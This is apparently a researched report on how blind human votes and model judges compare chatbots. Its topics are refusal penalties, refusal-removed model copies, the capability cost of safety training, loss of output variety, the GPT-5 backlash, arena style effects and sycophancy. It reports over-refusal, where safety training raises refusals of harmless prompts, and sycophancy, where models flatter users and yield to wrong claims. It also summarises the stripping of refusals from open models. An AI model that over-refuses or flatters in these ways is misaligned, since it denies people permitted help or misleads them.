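Developers often use a language model in place of human voters because it is faster and cheaper. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers that people had voted on.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: won | Lost | Tied | Technical refusals: won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 51% | 41% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
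| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 24% | 66% | 9% |

GPT-4o and Llama declared fewer ties than people did, which raised win rates for every kind of answer. The ratio of losses to wins is therefore a fairer comparison. Ethical refusals lost about six times for every win with human voters, 1.6 times with GPT-4o and about twice with Llama. For technical refusals, all three ratios were between 2 and 3. The models therefore rated mainly ethical refusals more favorably than people did. Pasch suspects this is because developers trained the models to give such refusals, but did not test this.

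By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses 10% of prompts would lose 16 Elo points with human voters, about 12 with Llama as the judge and only 7 with GPT-4o. A blind comparison that relied on a judge like GPT-4o would therefore miss more than half of the penalty that human voters give refusals. Pasch also warns of a feedback loop, in which developers use such judges to train new models and so reward refusals that users dislike.

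*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that model judges tended to favour complying in cases where human annotators disagreed about whether a model should have complied or refused. This is compatible with Pasch's result, because both of Pasch's judges also marked refusals down more often than they preferred them, though less strongly than the public did.

### How often newer models refuse

The votes Pasch analyzed are on models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a similar analysis for current ones. The penalty for each refusal depends on what people want from an answer, so it may not have changed much. But how often models refuse could have changed a good deal, and the Elo loss is roughly proportional to the refusal rate. By the plain averages, a model that refused 1% of prompts would lose fewer than 2 points.

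Refusal rates differ greatly between models, at least in one specialist field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. When replies that dodged the task are counted as refusals, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of the time, while Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6%.

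If everyone in an arena asked questions like these, a gap that large would amount to about 160 Elo points based on the plain averages, and probably more, because the rival would nearly always answer. But few people ask a chatbot to design a protein that binds to a toxin, so the study does not give a newer figure to replace Pasch's 2.66%.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model ought to refuse, each asking for practical help with making something more harmful. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, all ordinary releases rather than uncensored copies, refused about 1% of the time. Removing the refusals from one of these three would change almost none of its answers to such prompts, so a judge who saw only those answers would have little chance of telling the two versions apart.

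Anthropic's four models returned refusals to all 15 prompts every time, but those refusals came from a content filter outside the models. Voters would probably mark them down just as they would a model's own refusals.

A model that refuses often may still be good at judging requests. Grok 4.20 was the best of the 19 at refusing the most dangerous prompts while answering the harmless ones, yet it ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Nine models often gave hedged or incomplete help with the most dangerous prompts. A count of refusals would miss those replies, although Pasch's results for disclaimers suggest voters would penalise some of them.

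### What losing a vote shows about a refusal

When only the safety-tuned model refuses a prompt, people can immediately identify it from a flat refusal, and they will nearly always vote for the model that answers. This is little evidence about the models' other answers.

A refusal can lose a blind vote and still be right. The voter is the person who made the request, and the refusal may protect someone else. Zheng and colleagues found that participants preferred a full answer even when playing someone with a malicious motive, and that they reacted worse to a refusal in that role than when their motive was innocent. A model that refused only the people it should refuse would still lose their votes.

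Votes against over-refusals look the same. A model that won't tell a harmless joke loses to one that will, and the voter has a legitimate complaint. Since 70% of the refusals in Pasch's data followed prompts that OpenAI's filter had not flagged, many of the lost votes were probably such complaints. But the filter can't show which ones, because it classifies the text of a prompt and not what someone means to do with the answer. It might flag a novelist's murder scene and pass a politely worded request for help with stalking.

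To judge whether a refusal was right, someone has to consider the request and what an answer would make possible, as Weidener and colleagues did when they chose their 15 prompts. On those prompts, the models that refused would probably have lost a blind vote to the three that answered.

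## What differs when neither model refuses

When neither model refuses, a blind judge can compare only their answers. These could differ in accuracy, tone or what they leave out, and one model's answers could vary more than the other's over many requests. Researchers have measured all four differences, but mostly with automatic tests and language models as judges.

### What removing refusals does to ability

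An independent tester compared Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with a refusal-removed copy that had about 216,000 downloads. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copy scored 0.66 percentage points lower than the original (83.78% versus 84.44%). The gap was much larger on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but wrong answer, such as whether a juice fast can detoxify the body. The copy scored 5.75 points lower when it had to pick the one true answer from a list, and 6.87 points lower on a second measure, the total probability a model gives to all the true answers.

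The copy's maker had called the edit crude, so the tester made a second copy more carefully. The tester expected this to eliminate about three-quarters of the loss, but it eliminated only about an eighth. The table shows results for all three models from the same session.

| Model | True answers picked, out of 817 | Probability given to true answers | Refusals, out of 39 risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
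| Original | 329 | 58.4% | 35 |
| Popular copy | 282 | 51.3% | 7 |
| More careful copy | 288 | 52.2% | 0 |

The careful copy picked 41 fewer true answers than the original and 6 more than the popular copy, though the 6-answer difference could easily be chance. It also refused less often than the popular copy, so it did not keep its accuracy by retaining some of its refusals.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, 2026). Removing the model's refusals lowered its score by 0.7 points on MMLU and 7.1 on TruthfulQA, but barely changed its scores for common sense and following instructions. Many TruthfulQA questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and health myths, which developers also train models to treat carefully, so removing refusals may make a model less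 likely to contradict a popular claim. The tester suggested a similar explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

Most people would not notice this loss in a blind comparison. Even on questions designed to elicit wrong answers, the popular copy's net loss was about one answer in 17. The study of reliability labels also found that people are poor at spotting errors.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared 42 refusal-removed copies of ten open models with the originals on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. The average change for a copy ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Young counts differences of 1 or 2 points as noise, so even the best copy showed no clear improvement.

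Some copies did much worse on a single test than their averages suggest. One copy of OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2 points on a coding test. A copy of Gemma 4 31B, which Young made as a control and did not count among the 42, lost 53 points on a coding test. Anyone who ran its programs would have noticed. In an earlier paper, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) studied models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the range that includes the most common uncensored models. On school mathematics problems, the uncensored copies scored between 1.51 points higher and 18.81 points lower than the originals, with the worst copy falling from about 71% to 52%.

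These results count against the suggestion, made by ArliAI and others, that refusing holds back a model's other abilities. If it did, scores should often rise when refusals are removed, and they seldom do. But editing a model to remove refusals can also damage it, so a model that gained a point by no longer refusing and lost a point through the edit would look unchanged. The results are therefore good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one.

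Young's 2026 study also measured how much the copies differed from the originals on 350 harmless prompts. Young took each original model's answers and calculated their probability under both the original and the copy. The difference in log probability averaged 0.004 per token for the closest copy and 0.279 for the most distant.

Over a 200-token answer, a gap of 0.004 per token adds up to 0.8, which makes the text about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as probable under the original as under the copy. That would give a program only weak evidence of which model wrote it. A gap of 0.279 adds up to about 56, which would be overwhelming evidence. The originals refused some of these harmless prompts, which must have widened the gap, and a person reading the answers can't see these probabilities. Still, refusal-removed copies clearly differ a great deal in how closely they resemble their originals, so we could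 learn little about one copy from a blind test of another.

### What adding safety training does to ability

Removing a model's refusals does not undo its safety training, so the copies cannot show everything that safety training made worse. To find that out, researchers have to train the same model with and without safety examples and compare the results.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report losses that are among the largest on record. They trained a finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One set of examples used the same short piece of reasoning before a flat refusal, while the other included long reasoning before each refusal.

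Training on the short refusals cut the reasoning model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model it was built from. The short refusals may have taught it to stop reasoning. Training on the long examples lowered the average only to 56.3%, but did less for safety. The model answered 60.4% of harmful requests harmfully before this training, 30.8% after training on the long examples, and 0.8% after training on the short refusals.

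Huang and colleagues trained the model only on safety examples in its last stage of training, with no ordinary questions to maintain its other skills. This is not a sensible way to train a product. Tice and colleagues mixed a small share of safety examples into much other material.

One of the other models, from DeepSeek, lost almost no accuracy when it was trained on the long refusals. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 55.6% to 54.5%, a difference of two questions out of 198. A related DeepSeek model had written the refusals, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples reduce a model's accuracy less when they resemble its own writing. But the training also made the model only slightly safer.

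Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having a model rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With the original short refusals, the model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rephrased ones, it fell only to 48.7%, and the model was nearly as safe. Most of the loss therefore came from how the examples were written, not from learning to refuse. But rephrasing a different set of examples recovered only 3.4 points, so unfamiliar wording doesn't fully explain the loss.

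A newer approach nearly removes the loss by training on safety and reasoning together. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, calculate two directions at each step of training: the change to the weights that would most improve safety, g_s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, g_r. When the two conflict, the product g_s · g_r is negative, and the method replaces the safety step with

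g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

This subtracts the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning. The remainder is orthogonal to g_r, so a small step in that direction should leave reasoning roughly unchanged.

The table compares results from these three studies. Each used a different set of tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study and model size | Safety training | Average before | Average after |
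|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | Short refusals only | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion | Long, reasoned refusals only | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Short refusals only | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Short refusals, rephrased by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | Safety mixed with reasoning | 65.5 | 64.8 |
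| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion | Safety mixed with reasoning | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The new method's results varied somewhat around its averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose slightly. Other safety methods in the same comparison lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average by as much as 9 points.

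Safety training did make the 7-billion model refuse far more harmless prompts. In over-refusal tests, it went from refusing 4.7% of harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous, to refusing 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training mix reduced the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. The good reasoning scores seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because its safety scores are identical to those in the reasoning comparison. This fits the view that safety training has few drawbacks for users apart from refusals, but it also shows how much refusals can increase.

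*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on training a family of open models, contains the comparison closest to a developer's normal practice. The institute instruction-trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once on its full mix of examples and once without the safety data. The safety score was 93.1 with the safety data and 74.7 without it. On the 11 other tests, the safety-trained model averaged 57.1 and the other model averaged 56.5.

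One of those tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model to choose between the tested model's answers to everyday requests and another model's. Both versions won 12.4% of the time. This is some evidence that safety data doesn't have to make ordinary answers less appealing, though the judge was not a person and did not compare the two versions with each other.

The version without safety data still scored 74.7 for safety, so it was not really uncensored. GPT-4o wrote many of the ordinary training examples, and some of its caution may have carried over through them. The comparison also covers only one stage of training, before any training on the preferences of people or other models.

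Other researchers have found that mixing ordinary examples into safety training does not fully prevent the loss of general ability. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), larger gains in safety came with larger losses of general ability whichever ordinary data the researchers added. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) still describes "heavy" losses of general ability and widespread refusal of harmless requests in current safety training methods for reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the known remedies reduce the loss but that a slight one remains.

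Developers occasionally admit to a loss in performance. In *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), Meta says that in the last stage of training a small model, it gave up some benchmark performance to make the model safer and better at identifying itself. Meta does not say how large the loss was or how much of it came from safety.

How much capability a model loses to safety training therefore depends heavily on how the developer trains it. The loss can be severe when safety examples come alone at the end of training, and close to zero when the developer mixes them with plenty of other material. The severe losses are a poor estimate of what a commercial chatbot has lost, because large developers have the data and the incentive to avoid them.

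### Optimism, doubt and what gets left out

Two models with the same test scores can still write differently. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such differences with a task that gave the models no reason to refuse. Four models (Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and a refusal-removed copy of each) acted as the research director of a simulated investment fund. Each week for 18 weeks, they received the same briefing and had to bet on whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each model made every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so any difference between an original and its copy was a side effect of removing refusals.

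With each bet, the model also output its confidence and a sentence on what might be wrong with its decision. The table shows how each copy differed from its original.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the admission | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
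| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both copies were more optimistic and used fewer hedging words, but they were no better at predicting the market. A user might mistake their tone for frankness or insight. Stated confidence rose in one copy and fell in the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing refusals simply reveals the model's existing assessments.

The finding about optimism is the strongest, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. The result about doubt words is more tentative, because the list of words was compiled after the run. All the decisions were in Polish and in a single role, and the same maker produced both altered copies. Other copies might behave differently, and a model that is optimistic about shares may not be optimistic about other things.

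Fafuła also found two technical faults that could mislead anyone comparing models at home. In an early trial, the original and the copy had been compressed differently, and a striking result did not appear again with uncompressed models. Later, the Gemma copy came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. A user who downloads such a copy would probably not check for either fault and might attribute its effects to the missing refusals.

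Safety-tuned models may also leave things out. Wuhrmann and colleagues studied this for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to translate and summarise rulings, including graphic accounts of sexual offences and violence. They took 100 of the most severe passages from public rulings and turned them into 5,200 requests in four languages. The table shows how Llama 3.3 70B handled these requests before and after the researchers removed its refusals. Language models graded the responses.

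| Response | Original | Refusal-removed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 6.8% | 0% |
| Added a disclaimer | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Summary left out or softened explicit details | 12.3% | 3.7% |

The drop in sanitised summaries is the clearest sign in these studies that a safety-tuned model can leave out information without refusing, but the evidence is shaky. The figures come from only one of the judges, the judges agreed only moderately on what counted as sanitising, and the two models' summaries differed in length, which affects how much they leave out. When the researchers read some of the summaries themselves, however, they found that the original model sometimes dropped crucial details of an offence that the uncensored copy kept. Both models almost never sanitised translations, where leaving something out is plainly a mistake.

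Most of the disclaimers remained after the edit, as one would expect if the edit removes refusals but leaves much of a model's other caution in place. Disclaimers varied far more between companies' models than between Llama and its edited copy. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added a disclaimer to 26.5% of its translations, while Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added disclaimers. A clerk tired of content warnings could therefore benefit more from switching to another ordinary model than from removing Llama's refusals.

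None of these studies asked readers to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, so they do not show that people would notice any of these differences. They do allow a rough estimate of how useful each sign would be. Suppose one model shows a sign in a share p₁ of its answers and the other in a smaller share p₂. A judge who sees one answer from each, and goes only by that sign, has to guess whenever both answers show it or neither does. On average, then,

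proportion correct = 1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2

| Sign | Difference between original and copy | Right on a single pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 bets that a share will rise | 12.2 points | 56% |
| Summary of a court ruling is sanitised | 8.6 points | 54% |
| Qwen3 bets that a share will rise | 7.4 points | 54% |
| Answer includes a disclaimer | 2.8 points | 51% |

All of these results are close to guessing, and the court texts were chosen to be unusually severe. A judge would do better by combining several signs or by seeing many answers. If the original Gemma bet on a rise about half the time, someone who counted both its bets and those of its copy over 50 unrelated decisions would identify the more optimistic model nearly 90% of the time. A regular user could therefore be right that two models differ in temperament, even if voters comparing one pair of answers could not tell.

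*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) found that safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge of sensitive subjects intact. If it damaged that knowledge, the model's answers would be worse even when it did answer. The researchers asked 26 models 864 questions from large opinion surveys about the values of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. For 29 questions on subjects such as gay rights and domestic violence, they also measured the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers when it refused.

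On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the survey average, these hidden answers scored 0.718 and openly given answers scored 0.690. The gap is small and the two figures come from different prompts, but the scores suggest that the models contained the information and did not give it. OLMo 3 32B's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7% over three stages of training, while the answers it gave became no less accurate.

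This evidence is mainly about refusals and supports the view that they account for most of the loss. But on 9 of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily and got people's views wrong, and an uncensored copy would presumably get them wrong too.

### Fiction and the loss of variety

Novelists complain that safety-tuned models soften dark material and keep producing the same bland story. The court study lends some support to the complaint about softening. A model that omits the explicit details of a crime from a summary may well do the same in a murder scene, and removing its refusals might restore those details. But the study did not include fiction, and a writer may still find a full, gruesome scene dull.

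There is much more evidence for the complaint about sameness. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that raw models did better than their tuned versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one family of models from the raw version through three later training stages and found that the later training narrowed the range of themes, emotions and styles in the models' stories.

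Tuning can make a model's answers much less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the raw and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, which each answered 200 questions ten times. The researchers grouped answers with similar wording. The raw model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. On 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers were alike, compared with 1% for the raw model. These were factual questions from TruthfulQA, where consistent answers can be desirable. The same consistency would be a drawback for a novelist who wants ten different opening lines.

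These studies all compare a raw model with one that has been through every kind of later training, so they cannot show how much of the loss of variety comes from safety training. Research on individual training stages found that variety can disappear early. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers were already strikingly similar after instruction training, before preference training began.

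*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced two lines of models through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety in instruction training, while the other lost it when learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In the second line, a later stage that rewarded correct answers removed another 37% of the raw model's variety on a set of school mathematics problems. Safety can hardly explain that later loss. Once a model finds a method that reliably earns the reward, training gives it little incentive to try others.

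These results favour Yu and Gwern, who blame tuning in general. But safety training may still contribute, because instruction and preference training usually include some safety examples. Even a small share might have a large effect, since 1,000 badly chosen safety examples halved a reasoning model's scores. *Tulu 3* makes the right comparison, between a model trained with safety data and one trained without it, but its tests measured skills rather than the variety of the models' stories.

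If general tuning is the main cause, removing a model's refusals won't help writers who want more variety. They would have to use a raw model, which is harder to direct, or hope that developers find a way to preserve the variety. In the study of two model lines, one version trained only with rewards for checkable answers kept nearly all of the raw model's variety in stories. But its stories won only about half of their comparisons, so variety alone did not make them better.

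Variety is also almost impossible to judge from one answer. A model that writes the same story every time may write it well, and a voter who sees it once can't know that it repeats, as the novelist who has asked for a hundred stories does. A tied vote on single stories would therefore be no evidence against the novelist's complaint about repetition.

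## What a blind vote measures

Voters who can't see the models' names still choose by their own taste and can still miss mistakes. In August 2025, many ChatGPT users complained that a new model, GPT-5, was worse than GPT-4o. Two groups of voters then compared the models blind.

### The revolt over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. Some people had built their work around an older model, or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper ones. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One user, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and said people's attachment to particular models felt "different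 and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

The people complaining knew which model they were using, so their anger is poor evidence of how much the answers had changed.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both safety-tuned, and they differ in many ways. OpenAI presented GPT-5's chat model as the successor to GPT-4o, with fewer invented facts, better instruction following and a new method of safety training. It had also deliberately reduced sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to VentureBeat, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Votes between these two models can't show what a model loses through safety training, but they show what can happen when people test a popular complaint by comparing models without labels.

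An anonymous developer, known online as @flowersslop, built a website for the blind vote. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds. In each round they saw one prompt with an answer from each model, and at the end they learned which model they had favoured. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

Those people may not be typical, since a GPT-4o fan who unexpectedly chose GPT-5 has more reason to post the result than one who chose GPT-4o. Individual results were also very noisy. Someone picking at random would always finish five rounds with a favourite, and would split 20 rounds 12–8 or more unevenly about half the time.

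The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This also removed part of what users were arguing about. People who missed GPT-4o often liked its warm, expansive style, which short answers limit. A test of safety-tuned models would have the same problem if the experimenter deleted the warnings to keep judges from recognising the model, because warnings are one of the things users complain about.

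### A nearly even vote

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, funded and ran a more careful comparison. It paid 490 vetted evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes on each. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal subjects, asking for advice on sensitive problems, venting or just chatting. Surge left out science and advanced reasoning.

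The test was double-blind. Answers appeared under the names "Model A" and "Model B", assigned at random by software for each conversation. Evaluators marked each answer on 13 criteria, such as length, tone and emotional intelligence, and explained their marks in writing. They then said which answer was better overall, and by how much.

GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied. Surge first describes this as a slight preference for GPT-4o, but in its conclusion as "a clear preference". The first description is closer, since the vote without ties was about 408 to 366. If evaluators had no overall preference, one model or the other would still lead by at least that much about 13% of the time by chance.

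Even that calculation assumes that the conversations were independent. The 850 conversations came from 490 people, so some people must have voted more than once, which probably makes the evidence a little weaker. If GPT-4o's real share of the untied votes is the 52.7% observed here, Surge would have needed about 2,700 untied votes for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

The evaluators did notice differences. They flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers (about 77) and 2% of GPT-5's (about 17). They found GPT-4o more natural and GPT-5 better at inviting further conversation. One evaluator, who had asked about a lack of success in dating, preferred GPT-5 because GPT-4o offered reassurance and no constructive criticism. Another felt that GPT-4o was like a friend who sensed what they were feeling, while GPT-5 was logical and useful but missed the "vulnerability and yearning"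 in the prompt.

The close vote seems to reflect divided tastes at least as much as an inability to tell the models apart. Surge did not have people repeat their choices, which would have helped separate these explanations. The 9% figure for sycophancy probably understates flattery, because evaluators were marking faults and few people would report a compliment they enjoyed as a fault.

Surge concluded that the users who complained were right to feel that something had been lost. Surge sells human judgement, so it has an interest in finding that people notice things benchmarks miss. Its figures don't show a large loss for the average evaluator. People who had talked to GPT-4o every day for months could still have experienced a large loss, since spending an hour with two unnamed models is different.

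### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while the Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. To find out why, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, separated the effects of style and content, using a method it describes in *Does style matter?*

For every vote, LMSYS compared the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. It expressed each difference as a proportion:

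(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for very little between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled these differences and added them to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the arena's scores:

chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths, z is the list of style differences, and γ is the list of weights that measure how much each difference sways voters. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The strengths fitted to the votes rank the models with the estimated effect of style removed.

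Length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. Between two equally strong models, an answer that was one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the time. After adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) found an even clearer effect of length in an ordinary chat app that occasionally asked users to choose between two unnamed models' answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also favoured answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that people took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

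In a later update to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first place before the adjustment for style and came 12th after it. A rank that changes this much is hard to use as a measure of quality. The adjusted rank is not necessarily the true one either, because, as LMSYS pointed out, a model that explains its reasoning may write a longer and more accurate answer, in which case adjusting for length also removes some real quality.

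A safety-tuned model that adds a paragraph of warnings might gain some votes for length and lose others for caution. LMSYS noted that its method could also treat words associated with refusal as a feature of style. An arena could then estimate how a model would score if voters did not mind refusals, but not how good the model's answers would have been if it had not refused.

### When voters don't test ability

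Scale's first ranking, in September 2025, put GPT-5 Chat at the top, weeks after the user backlash against it. GPT-4o was not among the 13 entries, so the ranking doesn't show whether people preferred it to GPT-5. But the result suggests that people who couldn't see GPT-5's name didn't generally dislike its answers.

The reasoning version of GPT-5, which developers mostly use through the API, did much worse. After adjusting for style, Scale AI ranked it 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, the reverse of what capability benchmarks would suggest. Without the adjustment, low and medium effort tied for 18th and high came 20th. On prompts that Scale had annotators write to compare models' abilities, GPT-5 still lost most of its untied comparisons against 11 of 12 opponents.

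The prompts explain part of this, because people can't reward an ability that their questions don't require. In Scale's original report, only 12.4% of prompts concerned coding and 4.0% reasoning, and most needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education. On difficult prompts, the reasoning versions of Claude did beat the ordinary ones.

A refusal-removed copy could benefit in the same way. Some of the copies Young tested lost much of their ability at mathematics or coding, but voters who mostly chat or ask for simple information would seldom notice. A tied vote would then accurately reflect how the models handled those prompts but give a misleading picture of the copy's overall ability.

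### Flattery

In April 2025, a few months before GPT-5, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first tried the update on a small number of users, tracking their thumbs-up ratings and their choices in side-by-side comparisons. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and went ahead. It started withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

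OpenAI published no figures from that trial, but experiments have found the same attraction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were 10% less willing to repair the conflict.

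Each of those participants talked to only one chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

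More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly flattering, and one to be strongly flattering, while the fourth was left as it was. They tested each version's accuracy, then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one version. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the one told to be accurate, on five-point scales.

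| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after a user argued for a wrong answer | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The strongly flattering version gave way to the user almost every time, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary model's. Naveed and Fain think this may be because the ordinary model already flatters people a good deal. The wrong answers in the third column came from a separate test, and participants did not rate them, so the study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. It also can't show whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or the tone of it.

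In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used real votes to look at whether people prefer answers that agree with them. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was right. In 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer agreed with the user more strongly than the losing one in 28.4% of cases, less strongly in 19.8% and equally in 51.8%. So when the two answers differed in how strongly they agreed, the one that agreed more won about 59% of the time.

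The table shows the gap between the first two of those percentages, for all claims and for three kinds of claim. It also includes two other sets of human choices, one from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the other, Community Alignment, from people in five countries.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, and correct | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
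| Moral or interpersonal, and disputed | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and wrong | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because a model should agree with someone who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that voters teach models to flatter. The last row is still a concern for Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered wrong. People in the Community Alignment project leaned slightly the other way, so the same pair of models could get different results from different voters.

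Safety-tuned models may be at a disadvantage on those claims. Suppose someone describes a quarrel in which they behaved badly, and the safety-tuned model questions their conduct while its uncensored copy takes their side. Many arena voters would choose the copy. Their votes would record that preference, but not whether the other answer was moralising, as a critic of safety training would say, or honest, as a defender would.

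### The dispute over arena scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete there. The team analysed data on 2 million votes and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Arena replied that its policy on such tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could run them.

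Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the top score is probably due partly to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between.

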